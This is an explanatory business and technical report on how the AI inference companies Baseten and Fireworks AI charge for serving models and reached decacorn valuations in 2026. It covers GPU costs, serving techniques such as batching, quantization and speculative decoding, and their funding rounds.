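# How the AI inference companies Baseten and Fireworks came to be valued above $10 billion in 2026

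## What inference companies sell and how startups are valued

Baseten, of San Francisco, and Fireworks AI, of Redwood City, California, run trained AI models for other businesses and charge them for usage. In the last week of May 2026, The Information reported that Baseten was seeking money at a valuation of $11 billion, and Bloomberg reported that Fireworks was in talks at $15 billion. Renbarger and Weber (2026) presented both reports together in *Booming AI Revenues Boost Inference Startups to Decacorn Status*, an article for Newcomer, a newsletter about venture capital. A decacorn is a private startup valued at $10 billion or more, a threshold neither company had reached before.

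### Running a trained model

The AI models these companies serve consist mostly of very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer feeds a model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Inference is running the finished model on a new input to get an output. In the report's example, a person asks an AI system to plan a trip, and the model uses what it has learned about geography, transport and food to write an itinerary.

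A developer pays for a training run once per model, but inference costs money every time someone uses the model. In *Fireworks AI*, a company profile for Contrary Research, Bordeaux (2026) describes inference as a recurring cost that generally grows with an application's usage.

Models read and write text in pieces called tokens. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gives a rule of thumb of four characters or three-quarters of an English word per token, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words, or seven or eight novels. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those steps also count as output tokens, even if the user never sees them, so the visible answer can be a small part of the total.

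The work runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that were originally designed for computer graphics and can do thousands of calculations at once. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, a brief by the Bank for International Settlements economists Gambacorta and Shreeti, puts Nvidia's share of the GPU market at over 90%. The H100 and the newer B200, which appear in the price lists below, are both Nvidia GPUs.

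Whether an outside company can run a model depends on how the developer released it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with the hardware can download the model, run it and alter it. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through its developer or the developer's chosen partners, and customers send requests to it over an API, a connection through which one program calls another. Most of the ready-made models that inference companies offer are open-weight. Fireworks AI, for example, lists Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all from Chinese developers, alongside OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron models.

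Published weights also let companies that could never afford to build a model from scratch do post-training, which means training an existing model further on their own data or tasks. In fine-tuning, the model learns from additional examples, such as radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the training program rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Both methods give the company its own model, which it must then run itself or pay another company to run.

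### Between the chips and the applications

*Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: computing power, infrastructure such as data centers and cloud services, data tools, models, and applications. An inference company doesn't fit neatly into any of them. It rents chips from infrastructure companies, loads them with models from model developers, and sells use of the running models to application makers. End users seldom see its name. Someone who asks the note-taking program Notion for a summary, or accepts a suggested edit in the code editor Cursor, may be using a model that Fireworks runs.

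The company rents chips and adds software and the engineers who maintain it. According to Bordeaux, Fireworks obtains the GPUs, adds and removes them as traffic changes, tunes the model for speed, watches for faults and moves traffic elsewhere when a region fails. Application makers could do all this themselves with an open-weight model, but most do not want to.

Neither Baseten nor Fireworks owns the chips it uses. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, reports in its profile *Fireworks AI* that Fireworks gets its computing capacity from third parties. Sacra also counts more than 15 cloud providers supplying Baseten. Renbarger and Weber name Lambda and Crusoe as firms that own their hardware and also sell inference on it.

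Inference companies compete with both closed-model developers and hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. A business that wants AI in its product can use a closed-model developer, which handles the infrastructure, or a hyperscaler's AI service. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold nearly three-quarters of the cloud market, according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, and many businesses already have contracts with one of them. An inference company may therefore rent chips from a hyperscaler that is trying to win the same customers.

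### Ways of charging

Baseten and Fireworks charge in much the same units. The table gives current list prices; large customers negotiate lower ones.

| What the customer buys | Unit | Example | Who pays while a chip sits idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of shared servers | Million tokens | GLM 5.3 at Fireworks: $1.40 for input, $4.40 for output | The inference company |
| Dedicated GPUs | GPU second, minute or hour | One H100: $8.00 an hour at Fireworks, $6.50 at Baseten | The customer, as long as the GPU is on |
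| Reserved capacity | Contract, often for a year | Negotiated | The customer |
| Post-training | Million training tokens, or GPU time | GLM 5.3 at Fireworks: $14.58 per million tokens; GPUs from $8.00 an hour | The inference company if it bills by token, the customer if it bills by time |

On shared servers, many customers' requests run on the same GPUs. Fireworks AI charges separately for input, output and, at a lower rate, cached input, which is text the server has already processed, such as a long document that a user keeps asking about. A request to GLM 5.3 with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 1.8 cents, or about 0.8 cents if 9,000 of the input tokens are cached. Customers pay only for what they use, so Fireworks bears the cost of idle GPUs. Sharing GPUs reduces this idle time because customers are not all busiest at the same hour. Fireworks also sells spare capacity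 at half price, but may reject these requests when demand is heavy.

A customer with dedicated GPUs pays for time, including idle time, regardless of how many tokens the GPUs generate. Fireworks AI recommends this option for heavy use. A dedicated H100 costs $8.00 an hour, so it saves money only if the same traffic would cost more than that on the shared servers, which charge by the token. GPT OSS 120B costs $0.60 per million output tokens on the shared servers, so the break-even point for that model, ignoring input tokens, is about 13 million output tokens an hour per GPU.

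Both companies charge for idle time while a deployment is running. Fireworks AI's *Billing & scaling* warns that costs accumulate even when no requests arrive, although by default the company shuts a deployment down after an hour without traffic. Baseten's *Pricing built for growth* says that customers do not pay for idle time, but this is true only when no replicas (copies of the model, each on its own hardware) are running. Baseten bills every running replica by the minute, and it bills for start-up too. It advises against letting the number of replicas fall to zero for a live product, because the next user then has to wait while the model loads. A customer who keeps one H100 on around the clock pays $4,680 for a 30-day month. Baseten's default settings also keep some spare capacity running, because it adds a replica once the existing ones reach 70% of their target number of simultaneous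 requests and waits 15 minutes after traffic drops before removing any.

When a customer switches off a GPU that the inference company has leased for a longer term, the company has to cover the lease itself until it finds another customer. Reserved capacity solves this problem. Fireworks AI offers lower hourly GPU rates to customers who commit, typically for one year, and sells guaranteed throughput on its shared servers to customers who commit to spending a set amount per minute.

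The companies earn money from post-training twice, first for the training job and then for running the resulting model. Apart from the reservations, almost nothing on these price lists resembles a subscription, so revenue rises and falls with usage.

### How a funding round sets a valuation

A startup raises money by selling new shares to investors at an agreed price. Its valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. For example, if a company with 1 billion shares sells 100 million new ones at $10 each, it raises $1 billion and its 1.1 billion shares are worth $11 billion on paper. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the money just invested. The new investors own about 9.1% of the company. If the company had been valued at $11 billion before the investment, the same $1 billion would have bought them about 8.3%.

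A private valuation is based on the price a few investors have agreed to pay for a small part of the shares, so nobody in this example has offered $11 billion for the whole company. Most of the ways this valuation differs from a market price for the whole firm push it up. A listed company's price also comes from trades in a fraction of its shares, but many buyers and sellers revise it every day, and holders who think it is too high can sell. In a private round, people who think the price is too high just don't invest. The price can also differ within a round. Sacra's *Baseten* reports that the company's June 2026 round had one portion at $13 billion and another at $11 billion.

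Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which commonly give them the right, if the company is sold, to get their investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If the invented company later sold for $2 billion, a 9.1% stake would be worth about $182 million, but investors with this right could take their full $1 billion. Part of the $10 they paid per share bought this protection. Founders and employees with ordinary shares do not have it, so multiplying $10 by all 1.1 billion shares overstates what the company is worth.

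Young companies that spend more than they earn have no profits to measure, so investors commonly judge their price by the revenue multiple, which is the valuation divided by annualized revenue. Annualized revenue is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, so a company that takes in $50 million in one month reports $600 million. It is also called run rate or, loosely, ARR, which stands for annual recurring revenue. That term comes from subscription software, where customers have signed up for the coming months, while most customers who pay by the token have made no such commitment.

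A fast-growing company's valuation multiple depends heavily on the period used to measure revenue. If the invented company took in $10 million in each of eleven months and $50 million in the twelfth, its revenue for the year was $160 million, but its annualized revenue, based on the last month, was $600 million. At a valuation of $11 billion, its multiple is about 69 on the year's revenue and about 18 on annualized revenue. The annualized multiple is the better guide if monthly revenue stays at or above $50 million, but the full-year multiple is better if the increase came from a single large customer's one-off job.

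A revenue multiple also doesn't account for the cost of earning that revenue. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the service, which for an inference company is mainly rented GPUs. Sacra gives 70% or more as typical of subscription software, and inference companies have had lower margins. If a company with $600 million of revenue is valued at $11 billion, that is 26 times its gross profit at a 70% margin ($420 million) and 37 times at a 50% margin ($300 million).

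The margin depends on utilization, the share of the GPU capacity a company pays for that is doing work its customers pay for. If the invented company leases a GPU for $4 an hour and charges customers $8, its gross margin is 50% when it sells every hour. If it sells three hours out of four, it takes in an average of $6 for each $4 it spends, and the margin falls to a third. If it sells half the hours, the margin is zero. On shared servers, where customers pay by the token, the company can also earn more from the same lease by processing more tokens per hour.

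## 2019 to 2024: the two companies and the engineering of cheap model serving

### How Baseten came to sell inference

Tuhin Srivastava and Philip Howes, two of Baseten's founders, grew up together in Australia. In 2012 they met a third, Amir Haghighat, at Gumroad, an online marketplace for creative work where all three were early employees. In an interview with Greylock, a venture capital firm that invested in Baseten, Srivastava recalled that for a while Gumroad had more fraudulent sales than real ones. Within a few weeks he trained a model to catch them, but Gumroad had no engineers free to build the software around it, so he spent months learning to do that himself. Haghighat later had the same problem at Clover Health, a health insurer, where doctors received a model's predictions only as a spreadsheet and the company dropped the project.

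The three founded Baseten in 2019. Contrary Research counts a fourth founder, Pankaj Gupta, who came from Uber, but Baseten's launch announcement, published in BigDATAwire as *ML Toolkit Baseten Raises $20M Series A* (2022), names only the first three. The announcement reports an $8 million seed round, led by Greylock and South Park Commons, and a $12 million Series A, led by Greylock alone. (Series A is the first round after the seed, followed by Series B and so on.) Sacra lists different amounts and lead investors for both rounds, but the announcement is better evidence because it came from the company.

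The product Baseten launched in April 2022 went well beyond inference, letting data scientists build an entire application around a model, including the server, the connections to company data and the screens employees would use. Early customers included Patreon, which used it to moderate content. Srivastava told Greylock at the time that Baseten cared much more about getting business value from a model than about putting it behind an API, although serving models through an API is most of what Baseten sells today.

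One part of the early product, Truss, survived the change. It packages a model with the code and settings it needs, so that the model runs the same way on a laptop and on a server. Before Truss, a data scientist who wanted to run a colleague's model could spend hours recreating the colleague's set-up. Truss grew out of Baseten's internal software, according to Baseten's *Why we built and open-sourced a model serving solution*, and the company published the code on GitHub in July 2022 for anyone to use.

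Baseten said in 2025 that few teams had wanted to run large models between 2019 and 2022. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came out in August 2022, and ChatGPT followed in November. In Cerebral Valley's *Baseten is pushing the boundaries of AI Inference* (2024), Srivastava said that ChatGPT taught users to expect answers in real time and that Stable Diffusion gave developers a strong model they could run themselves. Baseten turned to inference in 2023, and the load on its servers grew more than 200-fold in twelve months.

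IVP and Spark Capital led Baseten's $40 million Series B in March 2024. SiliconANGLE's *Baseten nabs $40M for its cloud-based AI inference platform* (2024) cites Forbes figures that put the company's valuation at more than $200 million and its annual revenue in the "mid single-digit millions". If that means about $5 million, the valuation was already around 40 times revenue.

### Seven engineers from Meta and Google

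Fireworks was an inference company from its first product. Its chief executive, Lin Qiao, had been head of PyTorch at Meta. PyTorch is the open-source library that most AI researchers use to write and train neural networks, and much of the work on it is making the same calculation run faster on a given chip. Fireworks AI's *Meet the Founding Team* lists six other founders. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, Dmytro Ivchenko and James Reed had also worked on PyTorch. Benny Chen had led infrastructure for Meta's advertising, and Pawel Garbacki had led machine learning for its news feed. Chenyu Zhao came from Google, where he had led work on Vertex AI, its service for running models in the cloud.

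They founded the company in 2022 and opened the platform in August 2023, with Meta's Llama 2 among its first models. FinSMEs (2024) reported a $25 million Series A led by the venture firm Benchmark in March 2024, although Yahoo dates the investment to 2022. In July 2024 Sequoia Capital led a $52 million Series B, with Nvidia and its rival AMD taking part. The round valued the company at $552 million and brought the total raised to $77 million.

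Fireworks' platform was processing 25 billion tokens a day in March 2024, according to FinSMEs. Qiao (2024) gave a figure of 140 billion a day less than four months later in *Fireworks AI Raises $52M Series B to Lead Industry Shift*. Sonya Huang, the Sequoia partner who backed the company, described in *Fireworks* a market with "every startup claiming to have the best latency, throughput and cost". Latency is how long a user waits, and throughput is how many tokens a server produces per second for all its users together. Improving one tends to worsen the other.

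### What happens between the prompt and the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on all the earlier tokens. At each of its layers, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares a third list, the query, with all the earlier keys to measure which tokens matter, then blends their values accordingly.

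Serving a request therefore has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the server reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the GPU can process thousands of them at once, and the speed of this phase is limited by how fast the GPU can calculate. In the second, called decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

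The keys and values of old tokens do not change during decoding, so the server keeps them in a part of GPU memory called the KV cache instead of reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. This saves a great deal of computation but uses a lot of memory.

Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024 and Fireworks adapted for the code editor Cursor, has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, they fill 140 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 GPUs has 640 gigabytes of memory and can read about 26.8 terabytes from it per second. To write one token, the GPUs have to read every weight once, which takes at least 5.2 milliseconds. The calculation itself, roughly two operations per weight, would take less than 0.02 milliseconds at the chips' rated speed, so the GPUs spend nearly all their time waiting for data. Engineers call such work memory-bound. Fireworks AI's *FireAttention*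 (2024) also identifies memory bandwidth as the bottleneck during generation.

A single user could get at most about 190 tokens per second from this server, and almost all of its computing power would go unused. Prefill uses the hardware far more efficiently. The same eight GPUs could in principle read a 10,000-token prompt in about 0.2 seconds but would need more than 5 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer, so companies charge more for output than for input.

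### Putting many users on the same GPUs

Once the GPU has fetched a weight from memory, it can use that weight for many requests in almost no extra time. Servers therefore process requests in batches. With 100 requests in a batch, one pass through the weights produces 100 tokens, one for each request.

Early servers formed a batch, ran it to the end and only then accepted new requests. Suppose a batch holds three requests that need 50 tokens each and one that needs 500. The server runs 500 steps, and for 450 of them three of the four places are empty, so only about a third of the batch's capacity is used. In 2022 Yu and colleagues, mostly at Seoul National University, published Orca, a system that updates the batch after every token. When one answer ends, another request takes its place at the next step. This technique, now called continuous batching, fills the empty places, but when a new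 request has a long prompt, the other answers stall while the server processes it.

The KV cache limits the batch size. In Llama 3 70B, each token's keys and values take about 0.33 megabytes, so a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs 2.6 gigabytes. After loading the weights, the eight-GPU server has 500 gigabytes left, enough for about 190 such conversations. Meta designed the model so that groups of eight attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) share one set of keys and values. Without this sharing, the server could hold only an eighth as many conversations.

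In practice servers used to fit far fewer. Because an answer's length could not be known in advance, they reserved an unbroken stretch of memory for the longest possible one. Kwon and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2023 that only 20% to 38% of the memory reserved in this way held any data. Using a technique from operating systems, they divided the cache into small blocks, or pages, that can be stored anywhere in memory and assigned as an answer grows. Waste fell below 4%, and throughput increased by a factor of two to four at the same latency. The method requires more bookkeeping and creates a new risk that memory will run out when many answers run long at once, forcing the server to suspend some of them. The Berkeley group released its software, vLLM, as open source. It has since become a standard engine for serving models, and PyTorch lists most of the techniques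 in this section among vLLM's features.

Prompt caching, the technique behind the lower price of cached input, keeps the KV cache after an answer is finished. If the next request begins with the same text, the server skips that part of prefill. The match has to start at the first token, because every key and value depends on all the text before it. A developer who puts the current time at the top of each prompt therefore gets no benefit. The stored cache also takes up memory that could be used to serve other users. In the example, 10,000 tokens take 3.3 gigabytes. The request has to reach the machine that holds the cache, even if another machine is less busy.

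Large operators can remove the conflict between reading prompts and writing answers by giving each its own machines. One group of GPUs does prefill and sends the finished KV cache over the network to another group, which only decodes. Long prompts then no longer interrupt other people's answers, and the operator can choose different hardware or settings for each phase. However, gigabytes have to cross the network for every long prompt. The operator also has to guess how many machines each phase will need, because decoding machines cannot easily be switched to prefill when many long documents arrive at once. The best-known research designs, Splitwise and DistServe, appeared in late 2023 and early 2024. Fireworks AI had already listed "prefill disaggregation" in its launch post of August 2023, along with continuous batching and paged attention, but it did not publish separate measurements for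 any of the three.

### Smaller numbers

One way to reduce the time a GPU spends waiting for data is quantization, which stores the weights, and often the KV cache too, in fewer bits. With 8 bits instead of 16 for both, Llama 3 70B takes up 70 gigabytes and each conversation's cache takes up 1.3. The server from the example then has room for about 435 conversations instead of 190. Capacity more than doubles because the smaller weights also free up memory.

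How much rounding harms a model's accuracy depends on the number format. An integer format divides its range into equal steps. Language models produce a few very large values among many small ones, so steps wide enough to cover the large values lose detail in the small ones. Floating-point formats have finer steps near zero. In January 2024 Fireworks AI tested both kinds on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Some integer methods preserved the model's accuracy, but none of those made it faster when the server handled several requests at once. An 8-bit floating-point format, FP8, handled roughly twice as many requests per second as Fireworks' own 16-bit version, with little loss of accuracy on a standard exam of more than 14,000 questions.

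Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only some parts of the network, called experts. In that test, Fireworks ran its 8-bit version with three experts per token instead of the usual two, so the accuracy figures do not show the effect of rounding alone. Its headline claim was that it served Mixtral four times faster than vLLM, but it compared its 8-bit software with a 16-bit version of vLLM, because no open engine could then run Mixtral in FP8. About half of the fourfold gain came from the 8-bit format and the other half from better code, at least for the case Fireworks chose, with prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 50.

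The formats have kept shrinking with each generation of chips. Fireworks AI has since reported more than 250 tokens per second on Nvidia's B200 with a 4-bit format that the chip supports directly. The loss of quality is more noticeable at 4 bits. When Fireworks AI fine-tuned a model at 16 bits and then rounded it for serving, quality dropped significantly. Fireworks AI addressed this by imitating the rounding during training, so that the model adjusted to it. With enough data, the 4-bit model became as good as the 8-bit one, but it needed more training. The customer or the inference company pays for that extra training once, and every later request is cheaper.

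### Guessing ahead

Speculative decoding uses computing power that is idle while the GPU waits for data from memory. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a prompt. The large model keeps the tokens before the first wrong one and replaces that one with its own. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias at Google described the method in 2022 and proved that, with the right acceptance rule, the output has exactly the same probability distribution as the large model's own. They measured speed-ups of two to three times.

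The gain depends on how often the small model guesses correctly. If each guess has the same chance *a* of being right and the small model makes *k* guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is (1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*). With four guesses, the average is 3.4 tokens when *a* is 80% but only 1.9 when it is 50%, and the time spent running the small model reduces the gain further. The method can even slow down a busy server. With several hundred short conversations in the batch, calculation becomes the bottleneck, and checking wrong guesses takes time away from other users.

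Code editing suits it unusually well, because most of an edited file stays the same. Cursor explained in 2024 that it used the existing file as the guess, so the model could confirm long unchanged stretches at once and had to write only the changes. Qiao reported that Cursor's version of Llama 3 70B reached 1,000 tokens per second on Fireworks. Generating one token at a time, eight H100s are limited to about 190 tokens per second at 16 bits and 380 at 8 bits.

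### Many variants, and the wait for a cold start

If 100 customers of an inference company each fine-tune their own version of a 70-billion-weight model, and each version needs its own GPUs, most of those GPUs will sit idle most of the time. The solution comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a grid of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, about 67 million numbers, the correction can be the product of two thin grids, 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192. Together, these hold only about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

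A server can therefore load the base model once, keep many customers' corrections beside it and process all their requests in the same batch, which is called multi-LoRA serving. Fireworks offered it from its launch in 2023 and charged no more for a fine-tuned model than for the base model, however little traffic it had. According to Sacra's profile of Fireworks AI, this also makes commercial sense, because customers make more variants when each one costs almost nothing to host, and they stay. But all the variants have to share one base model, the corrections add some work to every step, and a customer who has retrained all the weights still needs separate GPUs.

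Baseten's original business is serving models on those separate GPUs, where the main saving comes from autoscaling, which switches off idle copies of a model and starts new ones when traffic returns. Each new copy involves a wait, called a cold start, while the system finds a free GPU, fetches the software and moves the weights into GPU memory. Srivastava told Cerebral Valley in 2024 that Baseten had cut this wait to under 10 seconds. According to Sacra, the system does this by splitting the weight files across machines and restoring a saved snapshot of the running model instead of starting it afresh. Sacra gives the figure for models of up to 20 gigabytes. At the same rate, the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B would take more than a minute, which is too long for someone waiting in a chat window, so customers have to keep more spare copies running for larger models.

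A model can start quickly only if a GPU is free. Before its Series B, Baseten began spreading its customers' models across several clouds and regions. In its funding post, it described this as a way for customers to avoid months of negotiation with cloud providers.

### The cost of a million tokens

All these techniques act on one formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly GPU cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilization)

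Here the hourly cost covers all the GPUs in the server, and tokens per second is their combined output at full load. For example, if eight GPUs cost $3 an hour each and together can generate 10,000 tokens per second, the server costs $24 an hour and can produce 36 million tokens in that time. A million tokens then cost $1.33 at 50% utilization and $2.67 at 25%.

The $3 is close to the actual rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put an H100 at $2.95 an hour on November 28, 2026, which changes the two results to $1.31 and $2.62. Prices also vary by measure and by when the lease was signed. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that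 one-year H100 contracts cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. A company that signed in March would still be paying $1.04 per million tokens at 50% utilization, a fifth less than one that rented at the late-November price.

Engineering changes the result much more than rent and utilization, which change it by a factor of about two. The next table applies the formula to the Llama 3 70B server from the earlier examples, with H100s at $2.95 and conversations of 8,000 tokens. The speeds are theoretical limits, well above what real servers reach, because they assume that the GPUs read memory at their rated speed and lose no time to anything else.

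| Set-up | Conversations at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 16-bit | 1 | 190 | 190 | $34.50 |
| Memory full, 16-bit | 190 | 42 | 8,000 | $0.82 |
| Memory full, 8-bit | 435 | 42 | 18,200 | $0.36 |

Batching cuts the cost by a factor of about 40, but each user gets the answer at less than a quarter of the speed. Inference companies offer different combinations of price and speed. Customers who need fast replies pay more per token because their requests run in smaller batches.

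Fireworks charges $0.60 per million output tokens for GPT OSS 120B. To cover its rent from output tokens alone, a server with eight H100s, rented at $2.95 an hour each and running at 50% utilization, would have to be capable of about 22,000 output tokens per second. Payments for input tokens would lower that requirement. GPT OSS 120B can reach such speeds more easily than Llama 3 70B because it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token.

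Newer chips do not always lower the cost of serving a model. EconoTimes put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, 3.2 times the rent of an H100, so it has to produce more than 3.2 times as many tokens per hour to save money. Its memory is about 2.4 times as fast as the H100's, which would not be enough on its own. The rest of the gain has to come from its larger memory, which allows bigger batches, and from 4-bit formats that the H100 does not support in hardware.

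### Whose software does the work

Most of the ideas above are public, so the two companies differ mainly in who writes the code. Fireworks writes its own, including FireAttention, a set of kernels (small programs that run directly on the GPU) tuned for particular chips and number formats. A layer above it, FireOptimizer, adjusts a deployment to the customer's traffic, for example by choosing how to guess upcoming tokens. Both are proprietary, and Sacra regards them as the reason Fireworks can earn more than a company that just resells GPU time.

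Baseten builds on engines that anyone can download. Baseten's *Truss* page lists vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM among the software that customers can deploy, alongside the company's own Baseten Inference Stack. SGLang is another open-source engine that came out of university research and is particularly good at prompt caching, and TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's library for its own GPUs. Baseten adds its own optimizations to these engines and wrote the surrounding systems that start copies, route requests and move work between clouds. When an open engine improves, Baseten can pass the improvement on to customers without writing it. Fireworks has to keep its own software ahead of the open engines, and whether it could do so became one of the main doubts about its value in 2026.

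The published speed comparisons do not show which approach is better. Fireworks compared itself with vLLM several times, claiming about three times its throughput in August 2023 and, in mid-2024, 3.7 times at 16 bits and 8 times at 8 bits. The 2024 test spread each model over two servers, which vLLM could not yet do, so Fireworks estimated vLLM's result by doubling its one-server result. vLLM has since added distributed serving, and all these ratios are for versions of it that are years old. Baseten said in 2025 that it beat competitors by 40% to 50% in 95% of head-to-head tests, but it did not name the competitors or the models.

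How a customer pays also affects who benefits from faster software. On Fireworks' shared servers, which charge per token, a 20% gain in throughput lets the company serve the same traffic with a sixth fewer GPUs, and it keeps the savings until competition forces prices down. On a dedicated GPU, the customer benefits first, because the same work takes fewer hours. Baseten, which began with dedicated GPUs, earns more from better engineering there only if customers accept a higher hourly price or bring it more work.

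## January 2025 to April 2026: why demand rose and valuations reached $5 billion

### Four rounds in eleven months

In February 2025, less than a year after its previous round, Baseten raised a $75 million Series C. IVP and Spark Capital led both rounds. Priyadarshini (2025), in *AI Startup*, gave the valuation as $825 million, about four times the 2024 figure. SiliconANGLE's *Baseten grabs $75M to crank up high-performance inference for AI workloads* (2025) put Baseten's total funding at $135 million, which equals the sum of the rounds Baseten had announced.

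In September 2025, Baseten raised $150 million more at a valuation of $2.15 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Bond. CapitalG, a growth fund owned by Google's parent company, was one of the new investors. Srivastava told Garfinkle (2025) that revenue had grown more than tenfold in twelve months, but gave no amount (*Baseten, AI inference unicorn, raises $150 million at $2.15 billion valuation*).

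Fireworks followed in October with a $250 million Series C led by Lightspeed Venture Partners, Index Ventures and Evantic. The round valued the company at $4 billion post-money, according to *Fireworks AI Raises $250 Million Series C at $4 Billion Valuation* (2025), a notice from its law firm, Orrick. Sacra reports that $20 million of the round bought shares from existing holders, so $230 million reached the company. In Fireworks AI's *We raised $250M To Help Enterprises Own Their AI*, Qiao put annualized revenue at more than $280 million.

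In January 2026, IVP and CapitalG led a third Baseten round, which raised $300 million at a $5 billion valuation. Nvidia reportedly contributed half (SiliconANGLE, *AI inference startup Baseten hits $5B valuation in $300M round*, 2026), making it an investor in a company that rents Nvidia chips.

| Round | Amount | Lead investors | Valuation | Annualized revenue near the date | Revenue multiple |
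|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten, February 2025 | $75 million | IVP, Spark Capital | $825 million | About $30 million (March 2025) | About 28 |
| Baseten, September 2025 | $150 million | Bond | $2.15 billion | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Fireworks, October 2025 | $250 million | Lightspeed, Index, Evantic | $4 billion | Over $280 million | About 14 |
| Baseten, January 2026 | $300 million | IVP, CapitalG | $5 billion | About $200 million (December 2025) | About 25 |

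Baseten's revenue figures in the table are estimates. Sacra puts the company's annualized revenue at $200 million in December 2025 and $600 million in March 2026. It says the March figure was up about 1,900%, or twentyfold, in a year, which implies about $30 million in March 2025. Contrary Research gives revenue of $2.7 million for 2023 and sixfold growth in fiscal 2024, or about $16 million for that whole year. The February 2025 multiple of about 51 is based on that $16 million. The September 2025 revenue figure has to be interpolated. If revenue grew at a steady rate between the March and December estimates, it was about $95 million when Bond invested, and the multiple was about 23.

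On these estimates, Baseten's valuation rose sixfold between February 2025 and January 2026 while its revenue rose nearly sevenfold. The higher valuation therefore came from revenue growth, and investors paid slightly less per dollar of revenue in January 2026 than investors had eleven months earlier.

Investors also paid far more per dollar of revenue for Baseten than for Fireworks, the larger company. Baseten's faster growth probably explains much of the difference. Its revenue had grown tenfold in a year, while Sacra's estimate of Fireworks' revenue at the end of 2025, about $305 million, is only about 9% above the figure Fireworks had announced two months before.

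### Agents multiply the tokens

A short question to a chatbot might use 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. A coding agent, a program in which a model works through a task in many steps and runs commands, uses far more. Suppose an agent fixing a bug starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. At each of 20 steps, it writes 500 tokens, perhaps a command or an edit, and gets back 1,500 tokens of file contents or test results. Each step sends the whole history to the model again, so the input adds up to 580,000 tokens and the output to 10,000. The total is 590 times that of the chatbot question. If the job takes 40 steps, the input grows to almost 2 million tokens, because each later step sends a longer history.

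This shift in usage appears in data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection and publishes how many tokens each model handles. Programming grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than 50% during 2025, Dataconomy reports, and agents came to produce more than half of the output tokens. Giveaways by companies including Cline, which makes a coding tool, inflated some of this volume.

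Demand for tokens is also high at large employers. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, and that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is about 700 million tokens per Meta employee. Neither figure is broken down by model, so both are evidence of demand for tokens in general and only indirect evidence of demand for Baseten or Fireworks.

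Agents are also harder to serve than chats. Epoch AI estimated how much the world's newest Nvidia chips, as of the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, they could produce 20 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to a long agent session, they could produce 500 million, or one-fortieth as many. The estimate assumes the chips process every prompt in full, so prompt caching would narrow the gap. But SemiAnalysis notes that for long conversations, operators have to move part of the cache to ordinary memory or disks and bring it back quickly. Few application makers have engineers who can build such a system, and an inference company can spread the cost over all its customers.

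### Open-weight models come within months of closed ones

For inference companies to benefit much from rising token use, some of it had to go to open-weight models that customers were willing to offer their own users. Baseten traces its growth through a series of model releases, from the speech model Whisper and Stable Diffusion in 2022, through Meta's Llama family, to what it calls a new open-source surge led by DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT OSS.

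By early 2026 the gap between open-weight and closed models on common coding tests was small. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Dataconomy, against 80.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, so the difference is three problems. Each fix is checked with the project's own tests. Two models with similar scores on a test they both mostly pass can still differ on harder work.

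Estimates of how far open models lag closed ones vary with who makes them and what they measure. Srivastava put open models within one quarter of the best closed ones on many benchmarks, according to TBPN Digest's *Baseten raises $303M Series D at $5B valuation* (2026) (Baseten calls the round a $300 million Series E). Blackbird, an Australian venture firm that joined the same round, called the gap "negligible" in its investment notes (Blackbird, 2026). Both profit if customers believe these estimates. An independent measurement from October 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, covering only cybersecurity skills, found that the best open-weight model, GLM 5.3, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

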